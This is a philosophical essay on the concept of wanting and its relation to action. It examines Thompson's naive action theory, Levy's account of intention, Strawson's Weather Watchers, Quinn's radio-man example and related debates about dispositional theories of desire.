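Taylor's schema does not presuppose action, since it applies to shivering, which is not an action. But it applies to shivering because it refers only to goals, and a body can have the goal of staying warm without wanting anything. When Taylor adds that the goal must be the agent's own purpose, he brings in both wanting and acting.

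Teleological realists hold that only actions can have this type of explanation, because only someone who is doing something can do it for an end. They also think the want itself presupposes action. If "she crossed because she wanted bread" means that she directed her crossing at getting bread, we can't say what her want contributes without talking about how she directs what she does. This is true even if she wants something other than an action, such as a warm room. If they are right that nobody can reduce this directing to causes, the concept thesis is true of the wants that explain what people do, though it might still be false of wants that nobody ever acts on.

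## What "because she wants to" tells us

A passer-by who asks why the woman is crossing the road might get any of these answers:

- "Because she wants to."
- "Because she wants to buy bread."
- "In order to buy bread."
- "Because she is buying bread."

All four can be true of the same crossing. The dispute about causes and ends mostly concerns how "because she wants to buy bread" relates to "in order to buy bread". In *Life and Action*, Thompson (2008) argues that philosophers should have started from "because she is buying bread", which does not mention wanting.

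### What each answer adds

"Because she wants to" gives no purpose beyond crossing the road, so it is useful mainly for what it rules out. If the woman is on her way to the bakery, the answer is misleading, because it suggests she has no further purpose. Alvarez imagines that Andrew returns stolen property and says he did it because he wanted to. He may mean that nobody forced him, that he thought it worth doing for its own sake and not just to avoid jail, or that he felt like it. Someone who says he sold his car "because I wanted to" may only be telling us to mind our own business.

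"Because she wants to buy bread" gives her purpose and suggests that she hasn't bought the bread yet. Similarly, according to *Reasoning about Want*, if we hear that Jiro wants to be a pilot, it is reasonable to conclude that he is not one. But this is only a suggestion, since we can say without contradiction that Jiro is a pilot and wants to be one.

When "because she wants to buy bread" is true, "in order to buy bread" is usually true too, but not always. Alvarez mentions a man who visits a psychoanalyst because he wants to marry his mother, but not in order to marry her. Similarly, if the woman is trying to give up bread and the bakery is on her side of the road, she might cross because she wants to buy bread, but in order to get away from the bakery. "In order to" excludes cases like these, where someone treats their own want as a problem to deal with.

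"Because she is buying bread" presents the crossing as part of a larger action already under way, so it is true only if she really is buying bread. If the bakery closed down yesterday and she doesn't know, she still wants to buy bread and is crossing in order to do so, but it is doubtful that she is buying any. But she need not succeed. If a cyclist knocks her down outside the shop, she was buying bread even though she never bought any.

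### The charge of emptiness

Many philosophers think that people who do something intentionally want to do it, at least in some sense. If so, once we know that the woman is crossing intentionally, we already know that she wants to cross. "Because she wants to" then seems only to repeat that her action is intentional.

Thomas Nagel made a related point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If the woman buys a second loaf because she remembers that the bakery will be shut tomorrow, we can say that she wants to provide for tomorrow. But on Nagel's view, this may be true simply because the thought of tomorrow moved her to act. We need not suppose that an earlier desire made the thought move her. Hunger is different, because it comes over us whether or not we have thought of any reason for it.

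This doesn't show that the want had no effect. As Davidson pointed out against Melden, a trivial causal statement can still be true. Nagel claimed only that we can't conclude that a desire explains an action just because it is correct to ascribe the desire, and he was right.

The charge also depends on which of Alvarez's two senses "want" has. Plausibly, every intentional action involves a want in the weak sense, even a dreaded visit to the dentist. G. F. Schueler calls wants in the strong sense, which contrast with duty, "proper desires". A man who visits a tedious uncle out of duty does so intentionally, but has no proper desire to. So "because he wants to" is informative in the strong sense but isn't true of everything people do intentionally, and although it may be true of all of it in the weak sense, it then adds little. Anyone who claims that desires explain all intentional actions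 has to avoid switching between the two senses.

Alvarez does not rely on Schueler's argument against the view that desires are the reasons for which we act, because it seems to assume the strong sense of "desire", and her opponents usually mean the weak one. She argues instead that even a very strong want is not a person's reason for acting. Suppose you are at a lecture and long to remove a thread from the jacket of the man in front of you. At first you decide not to, but the longing distracts you so much that you finally do. Alvarez says that your reason was that you would then be able to concentrate. Your longing made it true that removing the thread would help, but the fact that it would help, not the longing, counted in favour of removing it.

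In the weak sense, "because she wants to" can still be worth saying when it is unclear whether someone is acting intentionally. If the passer-by suspects that the woman is sleepwalking or that the crowd is pushing her across, he learns from the answer that she is crossing intentionally. That is all he learns, as the charge implies, but he didn't know it before.

The woman could cross the road intentionally without wanting bread, so "because she wants to buy bread" seems safe from the charge. But if she is crossing in order to buy bread, it follows that she wants to buy some, so mentioning her want seems to add nothing to mentioning her purpose. Alvarez accepts a version of this, because she thinks that anyone who mentions such a want is really stating a goal. On Alvarez's view, the woman's reason for crossing is that it will get her bread. That fact moves her only because she wants bread,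 but her want is a condition for its being her reason, not the reason itself.

Alvarez accepts that wants can explain actions. Fred gives to charity because he is generous, but he does not think of his generosity as a reason to give. In the same way, the woman's want can explain why she crosses without being what she sees in favour of crossing. Davidson could accept most of this, since he never said that people think about their own wants when they act. To that extent, he and Alvarez disagree about what to call a reason. But if we ascribe weak wants to people merely because they act for a purpose, we can fairly ask what such a want is, apart from the action and its purpose.

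### Explaining an action by a larger one

Thompson's answer begins with explanations that don't mention wants. A cook might say that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. Thompson calls this a *naive* explanation because it explains an action by a larger action that it is part of. "Because I want to make an omelette" is a *sophisticated* explanation. Thompson thinks the naive explanation is more basic, although Speaks (2009) notes in *Naive and sophisticated action theories* that it is natural to think that a sophisticated explanation lies behind every naive one, and that the naive one is just a convenient way of talking.

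Ordinary speech gives Thompson some support. We can say that somebody is doing something, is trying to do it, intends to do it or wants to do it, and each of these can explain any of the others. We say "She is crossing because she wants to buy bread", but also "She wants to cross because she is buying bread", where her action explains her want. Speaks counts sixteen combinations. Thompson also claims that doing something intentionally implies trying to do it, which implies intending to do it, which implies wanting to do it. People may object that they often intend to do things they don't want to do. Thompson replies that "want" has more than one sense, as when somebody says he wants to do his duty, not what he wants.

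Naive explanation can account for even small parts of an action. Suppose a man is pushing a stone from his gate to his well. If we ask why he is pushing it to the halfway point, he can answer that he is pushing it to the well. The same answer explains why he pushes it the first quarter of the way, or the first eighth. He does all of these things intentionally, and the whole push explains each of them without a separate want for each stretch.

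Thompson thinks that every intentional action explains smaller ones in this way, and that this is what distinguishes intentional actions from everything else we do. Speaks puts the claim in symbols, where φ and ψ stand for actions:

A is φing intentionally ↔ ∃ψ (A is ψing because A is φing)

Wilson's formula for intentional action refers to some further thing that a person acts in order to do, while Thompson's refers to some smaller thing that she does because of what she is doing. One thing that makes the woman's buying bread intentional is that she is crossing the road because she is buying it.

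### Why wanting is not like believing

Most philosophers regard wants, like beliefs, as *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes to something that could be true or false. Someone can believe that the bakery is open or want it to be open. But as Thompson points out, we say "She wants to walk to school" and never "She believes to walk to school". "To walk to school" describes something that can happen, not something that could be true or false.

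A defender of the usual view can rephrase the sentence as "She wants that she walks to school", which is clumsy but understandable. Speaks (2009), in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, sets out Thompson's reply, which depends on a grammatical distinction called *aspect*. "John walked to school" and "John was walking to school" are both in the past tense, but the first presents the walk as complete (*perfective* aspect) and the second as under way (*imperfective* aspect). Thompson calls phrases that allow this contrast *event-descriptions*. "Is taller than six feet" does not allow it, so it is a *state-description*.

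English has no perfective present, so "I walk to school" reports a habit rather than a single walk. If we rephrase "I intend to walk to school" as "I intend that I walk to school", I seem to be planning a habit. If we try "I intend that I am walking to school", I seem not to care whether I arrive. Thompson thinks every such version fails, and concludes that wanting and intending to do something are not attitudes to propositions.

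This argument is weaker than it looks. Speaks gives the example "My strongest desire is that Notre Dame win another national title before I die." "That Notre Dame win" describes a whole victory and not a habit of winning, so English can express a want for a completed event. Some wants are also for states. Jiro wants to be a pilot, and nobody can be halfway through being a pilot the way they can be halfway through a walk. The blog post *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011) adds that a theory needs more in its favour than fitting the way we speak. However, according to Bianchin (2015), in *Intentions and Intentionality*, Thompson concedes that languages mark aspect in different ways but thinks that the same structure underlies all of them.

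Whatever we decide about propositions, the grammar shows that wanting to do something involves wanting to finish it. Buying bread, for example, has a beginning, a middle and an end, and a person who wants to buy bread wants to get to the end.

### Wanting as an early stage of doing

If the woman crossed the road, then at some point she was crossing it. But "she was crossing" describes something unfinished, so it could be true even if she turned back before reaching the other side.

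Thompson noticed that explanations of what people do always seem to refer to something unfinished. We can say "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school", but "I walked to the corner because I walked to school" doesn't give my reason. "Because I wanted to walk to school", "because I was trying to" and "because I intended to" all do. His explanation is that giving the reason for an action means placing it in a "developing process". On this view, wanting can explain an action because "she wanted to cross", like "she was crossing", describes a crossing that is not yet complete. Speaks suggests reading wanting, intending and doing as stages of a single event.

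Thompson therefore denies that wants are states of mind. He adapts a phrase from the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that thoughts can be about things that do not exist, such as unicorns. In a passage quoted in *Life and Action, again* (2009), Thompson says that "try", "intend" and "want" express kinds of "imperfective inexistence". A completed crossing does not yet exist while the woman is crossing, or while she only wants to cross.

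To show that naive explanation comes first, Thompson imagines a society whose members explain actions only by other actions. They can still say "I am buying flour because I am baking tomorrow", although nobody is baking yet, and they can say of a man taking a nap that he is organising the peasants. Later they begin to say "I am going to bake" instead of "I am baking tomorrow". As Speaks explains, Thompson thinks this phrase presents the baking as unfinished and does not merely predict it. "She is buying flour because she is going to bake" gives her reason, whereas "because she will bake" does not. Finally, they introduce words like "want" and "intend" to distinguish cases where they expect the baking to be completed from cases where they don't.

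Thompson compares this with the history of money. People who have money and credit can still barter, and people could barter before there was money. It would be absurd to analyse every barter as two purchases whose debts cancel out. He thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they find a hidden want behind every naive explanation.

If Thompson is right about wanting, the concept thesis is true of wants to do things. On his view, the woman who wants to buy bread stands in a certain relation to an unfinished purchase, and nobody could understand this without the idea of buying something. Thompson goes further than Melden, who argued that we can't explain wanting without reference to action but said much less about what wanting is. But Thompson's account doesn't cover every want, since someone who wants tomorrow to be sunny isn't at an early stage of doing anything.

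The imaginary society is less convincing. Speaks (2009) asks in *Some objections to naive action theory* why we could not equally well imagine people who explain actions only by wants. Thompson might answer that these people would still need words for actions, such as "buy bread", to say what anyone wants. They would, but they could understand "buy bread" without ever explaining one action by another. So his reply would support the concept thesis without showing that naive explanation comes first.

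### Wants on which nobody has taken a step

In *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Levy describes his intention to go abroad on sabbatical in three years. He has made no arrangements and doesn't know what arrangements he will need, only that colleagues have managed it. Will Small, who develops Thompson's view, says that when people intend to do something later, the steps are already organised in their thoughts, because they know how they could do it. Levy replies that his intention is like an entry in a diary, since he has not thought about the steps at all and can put off even finding out what they are.

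According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson allows that in such cases a person's progress may be so slight, ineffective or often interrupted that it would be odd to say "He is doing it." Devlin Russell defends a similar view in *Intention as action under development* (2020), arguing that intentions are related to actions as tadpoles are to frogs. A tadpole has no legs, but it is already an early stage of a frog. On this view, Levy's intention can be an early stage of his sabbatical even though it includes nothing we would normally call a step.

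The comparison is more plausible for intentions than for wants. If nothing goes wrong, a tadpole becomes a frog, and Levy, who intends to go on sabbatical, will go. But when the woman wants to sit in the sun and decides to buy bread instead, nothing has gone wrong. If her want is an early stage of sitting on the bench, then most people are at an early stage of many things they will never do. Saying that her decision interrupted the sitting doesn't seem to help, because it is hard to see what it interrupted apart from the want itself.

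### Attempts that fail from the start

In an example from Speaks, a man says he is getting a knife because he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then finds that there is no jelly. He was not making the sandwich, so his explanation was false. But he did get the knife for a reason, and the obvious candidate is that he wanted to make a sandwich. If there had been jelly, things would have seemed the same to him, so arguably his reason would have been the same too. If so, his wanting to make a sandwich is the real explanation even when he is in fact making one.

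Philosophers have used a similar argument about perception. A person who hallucinates a dagger doesn't see a real one, and since her experience may be just like seeing a dagger, some conclude that nobody ever sees daggers directly. Thompson thinks the argument about action leads to an equally strange result. If all the knives are dirty, the man doesn't even get a knife, but he still had a reason for something, presumably for trying to get one. By the same reasoning, people who do get a knife only ever have a reason for *trying* to get it, and nobody has a reason for doing anything. Thompson finds this absurd, but as Speaks says, even if it is, that shows only that the argument contains a mistake and doesn't tell us where.

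Thompson's other reply is that the two cases are less different than they seem. If wanting to make a sandwich were a state like belief, a successful cook and an unsuccessful one would act for quite different kinds of reason. But if wanting and making are both ways of being partway to a finished sandwich, the explanations are of the same kind. This reply relies on his account of wanting, so it can't also be an argument for it. It is also strained when success was never possible. If the bakery no longer exists, there is no purchase for the woman to be partway through. She only has a purchase in mind, and that sounds like the sort of mental state Thompson wanted to avoid.

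Bianchin argues that we need such states anyway. When he writes a sentence because he is writing a paper, he has the paper in mind and fits the sentence to it. He thinks it natural to call this following a plan. Devlin Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, answers that people can coordinate what they do without a separate mental state of intention, because an intention is itself an action, and some of its parts do the coordinating. Outlining the paper might be one such part. But it is hard to describe outlining without saying that the writer has an idea of the finished paper.

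### Infinitely many actions

On Thompson's definition, the man is pushing the stone to the well intentionally only if he does something smaller because he is pushing it there. If he does the smaller thing for that reason, he does it intentionally too, so he must do something smaller still because he is doing that. This never ends, so anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many. Thompson accepts this, and thinks it seems impossible only to people who assume that we must think of each action before we perform it. The man does not plan to push the stone from the fourth metre to the fifth, but he can tell us why he is doing it if we ask.

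This is a good answer about actions, but it makes his view of wanting harder to accept. He holds that doing something intentionally implies wanting to do it, so the man must also have infinitely many wants, as Speaks hints. We can avoid this result by saying that to have these wants is just to be pushing the stone intentionally. But then the charge of emptiness is correct about "because he wants to push it from the fourth metre to the fifth".

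The blog post *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* reports Elijah Millgram's objection that some actions, such as blinking or reading a stop sign at a glance, seem to have no parts. Thompson could deny that these are intentional. Many philosophers believe that all intentional actions are built up from basic ones, which people don't perform by doing anything else, while Thompson believes that none are. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, takes a position between these two, that it is up to agents how their actions divide. On that view, the man may be performing one long push or a series of short ones.

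### The missing account of "because"

"He broke his nose because he tripped on the rug" has the same form as "She is crossing because she is buying bread", but tripping was not his reason for breaking his nose. Speaks complains that Thompson never explains the difference. The difference can't be that she would not have crossed if she had not been buying bread, since the man would not have broken his nose if he had not tripped. Speaks suggests imagining a complete list of everyone's actions and mental states and the causal relations between them. Davidson could use this list to work out which actions were intentional, except in cases like the nervous climber's, but it is unclear what Thompson would need to add to it.

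Bianchin points out that things without minds also fit the pattern. A tree is leaning because it is falling down, and a missile is turning left because it is going to hit its target. He concludes that human actions are special because people represent their goals. Davidson's challenge is a problem here too. If the woman is buying bread and also getting out of the sun, crossing is part of both. Thompson needs to say what it means for her to be crossing because of one and not the other.

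Not every reason for acting mentions a larger action, either. The blog post *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* gives the example of someone who goes to hospital because her throat hurts. It also raises the question of what explains the largest action. The cook breaks eggs because she is making an omelette, but she may not be making the omelette as part of anything else. Thompson does not claim that there is always a larger action, but where there isn't one, we have to explain what she does in some other way, perhaps by what she wants.

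Bianchin's most general objection is that we can't explain action by using the idea of action. Thompson could reply that he isn't trying to explain it to someone who lacks the idea. *Action as a form of temporal unity* (2016) defends a related view and attributes it to Anscombe. On this view, an action is a special kind of process that is itself an exercise of reason, so we can describe it informatively without breaking it down into movements and mental causes. That would distinguish the woman's crossing from a tree's fall, but it would not explain what makes bread, rather than shade, her reason for crossing.

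### Levy's alternative

Levy agrees with Thompson that we should explain intending by acting, but not that someone who intends to do something must already be on the way to doing it. He starts with the intention a person has while acting. On his view, to have such an intention is either to be doing the thing intentionally or to be performing "some kind of botched" version of it, and the two cases share no mental state. He compares the botched version to a broken clock, which we can explain only by first explaining what a working clock does.

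The obvious objection is that success and failure can feel the same. A blindfolded woman who doesn't know that her arm has just become paralysed may try to raise it and be surprised, when the blindfold comes off, that it hasn't moved. Surely she had the same intention as someone whose arm goes up. Levy replies that such cases are too rare to show that successful and failed attempts always involve the same state. Usually, people whose attempts go wrong notice, and then try again, use other means or give up, so their minds differ from those of people who succeed. His opponents can say that the same intention includes a readiness to do all these things, and that circumstances determine which of them a person does.

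Levy answers with the example of a company's chief executive who is interviewing candidates. We could explain this by saying that she *intends* to expand the business, or that she *is* expanding it. He thinks the second explanation is better, because interviews are more likely if she is expanding. If she only intended to expand and her plans had stalled, she might hesitate to hire anyone. But an explanation isn't better just because it makes what it explains more likely. "She is interviewing candidates because she is interviewing candidates in her office" makes the interviews certain but doesn't explain them.

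Levy's account handles the sabbatical better than Thompson's. He allows that an intention for the future may be a mental state, and describes it as the state that, if it lasts until the time comes, will lead the person either to do the thing intentionally or to botch it. The intention to go abroad is therefore not an early stage of going, but we still have to mention going abroad to say what the intention is. If Levy is right, the concept thesis can be true of intentions even if Thompson is wrong to deny that they are states of mind.

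This account is harder to extend to wants. The woman who wants to sit in the sun but goes to buy bread is neither sitting on the bench nor botching an attempt to sit there. We could say her want is a state that would lead her to sit there if she did not want something else more. But that is close to the dispositional theory of desire, which Levy's opponents could accept. This description of her want also uses the idea of her doing something.

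## Wanting without acting, and acting without wanting

According to the dispositional theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Philosophers have tried to refute this by describing either a creature that wants something without having such a disposition or one that has the disposition without wanting anything.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines a race of intelligent beings who are rooted to the ground. He calls them the Weather Watchers. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they care a great deal about the local weather. One of them might long for the sun all morning and be delighted when it comes out. But none of them can do anything. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, explain how far Strawson takes this. The Weather Watchers have no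 means of moving, cannot direct their own thoughts, and know that they can't change the weather. They are "not even disposed to behave in any way". Strawson's argument runs:

1. We can imagine the Weather Watchers without contradiction.
2. They want the weather to be one way and not another.
3. They have no disposition to act.
4. So a creature could want something without being disposed to act.

If the argument works, it refutes the dispositional theory. It also refutes the capacity thesis, because the Weather Watchers are unable to act.

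The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Strawson's point might apply to real people whose brain injuries have removed their dispositions to act. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, broadly agrees with Strawson, but points out that a paralysed person still has dispositions to act and is frustrated partly because she cannot act on them. Strawson therefore needs a patient who has lost the disposition to act as well as the ability, and it is less clear that such a patient still wants things.

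### Dispositions that can never show themselves

Döring and Eker reject the third step. They hold that anyone who desires something is disposed to do whatever she takes to help bring it about, and they argue that even a Weather Watcher has dispositions of this kind. Suppose that Wendy the Weather Watcher is strongly in favour of a snow shower and dislikes rain. Compare two statements about her:

- If Wendy thought that picturing snow would help to bring snow, and if she could picture things at will, she would picture snow.
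- If Wendy thought that picturing rain would help to bring rain, and if she could picture things at will, she would picture rain.

The first seems true and the second false. Since Wendy will never picture anything at will, the difference must lie in what she is like now. Döring and Eker conclude that she has a disposition that can never show itself.

The standard theory of such statements counts "if A were so, B would be so" as true when B holds in the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. This creates a difficulty if Wendy is unable to act by nature. There is then no possible situation in which she pictures things at will, so the theory makes both statements true by default. Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory. In one of their examples, John is fascinated by the Belle Époque and has no interest in the early Middle Ages. Even if nobody could possibly travel into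 the past, it seems true that John would choose the Belle Époque if he could, and false that he would choose the Middle Ages.

Strawson anticipated a reply like this. He held that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning it into an agent. Milligan illustrates the rule with his own habit of applauding at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals in his body would applaud too if it were organised as he is, but we don't say that the heap is disposed to applaud. Similarly, Wendy would have to become an agent before she could picture snow at will. However, the heap has no attitude to Wagner until somebody turns it into a person, whereas Wendy already prefers snow to rain and would keep that preference if she gained the power to act.

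Milligan adds a rule, because a disposition with broad enough triggers could fit anybody. Gandhi would have tried to commit serial murder if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the time was right, but it would be absurd to say that he had a disposition to murder. Milligan therefore excludes from the triggers any change in what a person thinks desirable or in her beliefs about which acts would bring it about. Someone who would act only after such a change has, at most, a disposition to acquire a disposition. Some of Strawson's critics call this distinction a quibble. Milligan answers that it matters when we judge people's characters, since a man with a murderous disposition is corrupt, while a man who might acquire one is at worst weak.

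The example of Gandhi supports only the first half of this rule, that we shouldn't count what a person would do if she had different values. But suppose the woman who wants bread learns that the petrol station sells it too, and goes there. Her belief about how to get bread has changed, yet it would be strange to say that she has only now become disposed to do what will get her bread. She was ready all along to do whatever she thought would work, and on the dispositional theory, a desire is this general readiness. The second half of Milligan's rule excludes the theory without giving a reason to think it false.

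The example of Wendy faces a better objection. We know that she would picture snow and not rain because Döring and Eker have told us which she favours. Strawson could agree that she would picture snow, but say that she would do so *because* she wants snow. If so, the disposition follows from her want and doesn't help to explain what her want is. Döring and Eker have given a good reason to think that desires always come with dispositions, but the example does not show that the disposition is part of what a desire consists in, as they also hold.

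### Desiring and only wishing

Döring and Eker think that Wendy has the right disposition but deny that she desires snow. They also require that a person who desires something not think that nothing she could do would help bring it about. If she does think this, she can only wish for it. The Weather Watchers know that they can't affect the weather, so on this view they only wish for snow or sunshine.

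The condition also covers more familiar cases. Timothy Schroeder imagines an ancient Greek mathematician who longs for pi to be irrational. Döring and Eker reply that the mathematician has the disposition, since he would act if he wrongly came to believe that acting would help. But he knows that he can't affect the value of pi, so he merely wishes. Likewise, we can wish, but not desire, that Mozart had lived into his seventies.

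Schroeder's other example is a person who wants a committee to decide in her favour without her doing anything. Döring and Eker accept that she has a desire and identify actions that go with it. She is disposed to keep out of the committee's way, and if she heard that a well-connected uncle was about to make phone calls for her, she would ask him not to. Similarly, the football supporter who wants his team to win without his help would try to stop a friend from bribing the referee.

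As evidence for their distinction, Döring and Eker point out that we can say "I wish that he were here" but not "I want that he were here", though they admit that a grieving person may well say "I want him back!" Other sentences fit their distinction less well. A mother whose daughter sat an exam last week can say "I want her to have passed", although she knows that she can't change the result. Döring and Eker could call this a hope, but they would then be correcting the ordinary usage they cite as evidence.

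Milligan lists many desires that nobody could act on, such as wanting to know what it is like to be a bat, or wanting something to be happening on a distant planet. He calls these *helpless* desires and points out that some are very deep. People who have lost someone want that person back, knowing nothing can be done. This desire is a poor example for Strawson's purposes, though, because grief usually disposes people to do things, even if those things could not bring the person back.

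A *whimsical* desire, in Milligan's sense, is a helpless desire for something that the person does not value for its own sake and does not need for her life to go well, such as wanting the sun to shine on some day in the remote future. Such desires are the most likely to come without any disposition to act, but they are also easy to dismiss as idle speculation. Milligan replies that they can have a "borrowed seriousness". He imagines a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is nothing but H₂O. The man wants his friend to be right, so if he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H₂O, even though he has no interest in the planet and is not frustrated that he cannot affect it.

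This is a good reason to take the man's desire seriously, but a weaker reason to think he has no disposition to act on it. If he came to believe he could make Torter turn out to be H₂O by pressing a button, he might well press it for his friend's sake. Milligan can exclude this case only by appealing to the second half of his rule about triggers.

Döring and Eker's distinction between desiring and wishing has an odd consequence. Suppose Wendy forgets that she can't affect the weather and begins to wonder whether picturing snow would help. She no longer thinks that nothing she could do would make a difference, so their condition no longer prevents her from desiring snow. Yet she is just as unable to act as before, and she feels the same about snow. On this account, then, Wendy's knowledge that she was powerless, rather than her powerlessness itself, stopped her from desiring snow, so the account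 doesn't support the capacity thesis.

Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post, makes a related objection to another of Döring and Eker's conditions, that nobody can desire what she thinks is already so. Somebody who wants God to exist may at first be unsure, then come to believe that God exists, and later become convinced that there is no God. By this condition, her desire disappears when she starts to believe and returns when she stops. The post compares this with thinking that a magnetic field vanishes when somebody breaks the compass. Döring and Eker can reply that something lasts through these changes, because they think that wishing and being glad also involve inclinations to act. But that reply makes the difference between desiring and wishing look less important. If Wendy's state is the same in every other way, calling it a wish makes little difference to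 Strawson's argument.

### Mental acts and inner signs

Perhaps the Weather Watchers do act, but only mentally, as someone does when she works out a sum in her head. Strawson stipulates that they don't, since thoughts and feelings only come to them. One may doubt whether such a being could be intelligent, because comparing today's clouds with yesterday's seems to be something a person does. But people's longings often come to them unbidden, and a Weather Watcher needs no more than that to long for the sun. Even if she did compare clouds in her mind, that would not be an attempt to get the sunshine she wants.

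In another chapter of the same book, Alvarez also treats desires as dispositions, but holds that acting is only one of their manifestations. Someone who wants to buy a car may save money for it, swear when car taxes go up, or daydream about driving. None of these in particular is necessary, but the desire must have been manifested in at least one such way. Alvarez therefore calls desires "manifestation-dependent" dispositions. They are like being a smoker, which requires having smoked, and unlike fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking. On this view, someone who has never had a thought or a feeling about becoming a lawyer, and has never done anything towards it, doesn't want to become one. A person in a coma can keep the desires she has already manifested, but she cannot acquire new ones.

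People sometimes seem to discover desires they had all along. In one of Alvarez's examples, a woman feels envious when she hears of a friend's professional success and realises she wants recognition herself. If she can now see that some of her past actions were aimed at recognition, the desire had already shown itself. Otherwise, Alvarez sees no grounds for saying she had it before she felt the envy. But the envy itself may be grounds for saying so, since people don't usually envy others for things they didn't want a moment earlier.

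On Alvarez's account, the Weather Watchers seem to have desires. They think about the sun, long for it, and are delighted when it appears, all of which are signs of desire that do not require action. So a philosopher can hold that desires are dispositions and still accept most of Strawson's story, as long as she denies that all these dispositions are dispositions to act.

### Understanding the Weather Watchers

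A follower of Anscombe might instead reply that when Strawson writes that the Weather Watchers desire things, we understand him because we already know what it is for people to desire things. We learned this from people who carry umbrellas and move their chairs into the sun. We count Wendy's longing as a kind of wanting because it resembles the longing of people who would act on it if they could. On this view, creatures that can't act might have wants, but only in a sense we understand by starting from creatures that can.

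Anyone who replies this way gives up the capacity thesis to keep the concept thesis. Strawson can answer that wanting may be like a lock, which the locksmith can explain without studying how people learn or use the word. That is fair, but Strawson then needs some other explanation of wanting, and the story of the Weather Watchers does not provide one. We learn from it that they want sunshine, but not whether anyone could say what their wanting is without mentioning action.

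### The man who turns on radios

Other counterexamples describe people who are disposed to act in a certain way but do not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a woman who tends to stutter but has no desire to. Michael Smith's version of the dispositional theory avoids this case, because she isn't disposed to do whatever she *believes* will make her stutter. A case devised by Dennis Stampe is harder for Smith's version to handle. A tennis player believes that if he serves in a certain way, he will double fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves in just that way. His belief has disposed him to do what he thinks will produce a double fault, even though he doesn't want one.

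Ruth Millikan and David Papineau define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. This deals with the tennis player, since making him double fault is not the function of his belief. But some philosophers think that judging an action to be good or obligatory can also move a person to do it, even if she has no desire to. If they are right, producing action is not unique to desire.

In the best-known example, Warren Quinn imagines being in "a strange functional state" that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not do it to hear anything, and he sees nothing good in having the radios on. The dispositional theory seems to imply that he wants to turn them on. Quinn thought the disposition alone could not make sense of what he does, and others have concluded that someone in this state has no real desire, because people can desire only what they see as good in some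 way. Anscombe's remarks give reason both to say that such a person wants to turn on the radios and to deny it. He tries to get them turned on, which is her primitive sign of wanting, but he cannot say what is desirable about it.

Döring and Eker test Quinn's explanation by adding what he thinks is missing. Suppose the man believes that turning on radios is good in itself. His behaviour is still bizarre, and so is his belief. They conclude that his behaviour is strange because of his goal, not because he fails to see the goal as good, and that someone who pursues an absurd goal is still pursuing a goal. In their introduction, Lauria and Deonna object that a woman who did believe this would be irrational if she left the radios off, however odd her belief. That may be true, but it shows only that such a belief could justify her action in her own eyes, not that wanting something requires such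 a belief. In a more ordinary example from Döring and Eker, a person in a business meeting remembers a joke. He knows that it is offensive and not at all funny, and he sees nothing good in telling it, but he may still want to.

They also think that Quinn tells us too little about his radio man. If he has a compulsion that interrupts everything else he tries to do, they would say that he has an urge and not a desire. On their view, a desire disposes people to form plans and policies for satisfying it, while people have to plan around a compulsion. So the radio man wants to turn on radios if he sets aside Saturdays for touring the electrical shops, but not if he takes a longer route home to avoid them.

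This test is too strict if it applies to every desire. A cat has desires but no policies, and Döring and Eker themselves rely on the desires of animals and infants when they criticise the view that a desire is a belief about what is good. The test also misclassifies some people who do make plans, like the woman who crosses the road to avoid the bakery because she wants bread.

Quinn's example therefore shows that being disposed to turn on radios is not obviously the same as wanting to turn them on, but it doesn't show that we must see some good in what we want. A dispositional theorist must either accept that the man wants to turn them on or say which further dispositions he lacks. The second option is more plausible, but the test of plans and policies does not yet identify those dispositions.

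### Wanting as lacking what one needs

Hunter would reject the assumption behind all these examples, that wanting has something special to do with being moved to act. According to *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, wanting something is just lacking and needing it, and a thing needs something only if it belongs to a kind whose good members have it.

A good knife is sharp, so a blunt knife wants sharpness. No pebble is a better pebble than any other, so a pebble wants nothing just by being a pebble. Hunter writes "only if" because not every kind gives its members real needs. A good assassin may need a compact weapon, but if Susan ought not to be an assassin, her choice of career may not give her that need. Action comes in only later, when a person knows that she wants something and can act on this knowledge as she can on any other fact.

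On this definition, a thirsty Weather Watcher wants rain if rain would keep her healthy, whether or not she cares about it. Wendy longs for snow, but she wants it only if she also needs it. Quinn's man could turn on radios all his life without wanting to. Hunter also thinks that a person can crave something she does not want.

This makes both wanting without acting and acting without wanting easy to understand, but it does so by leaving out what Strawson and Quinn were asking about. Strawson was interested in creatures who care about the weather, and a knife does not care whether it is sharp. Hunter feels "some attraction" to the suggestion that his definition captures only one use of the word "want". If so, the dispositional theory could still be true of wanting in the sense that Wendy wants snow.

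### How the theses fare

The capacity thesis fares worst. On Alvarez's account, and on Döring and Eker's conditions as they stand, a creature that can't act can still have desires, provided that it longs for things and doesn't know that it is powerless. The thesis holds only for wanting in Anscombe's narrow sense.

The Weather Watchers are not a counterexample to the evidence thesis, because it concerns only the basic cases. Explorers who found them would probably take them for plants. Atheist Ethicist argues that we would have no reason to ascribe desires to such beings, since we use desires to explain and predict what creatures do. But this argument concerns our reasons for ascribing desires, and doesn't show that the Weather Watchers would have none.

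The identification thesis looks doubtful for wants whose objects are not actions. Suppose we ask whether Wendy wants snow or only the silence that comes with it. We might find out which a person wants by seeing whether they open the window or put in earplugs. For Wendy, the answer depends on whether a silent day without snow pleases her as much, and we can describe this without mentioning anything she does or would do. But if she watches a bird and longs to fly, we can't say what she wants without describing an action, even though she will never perform it.

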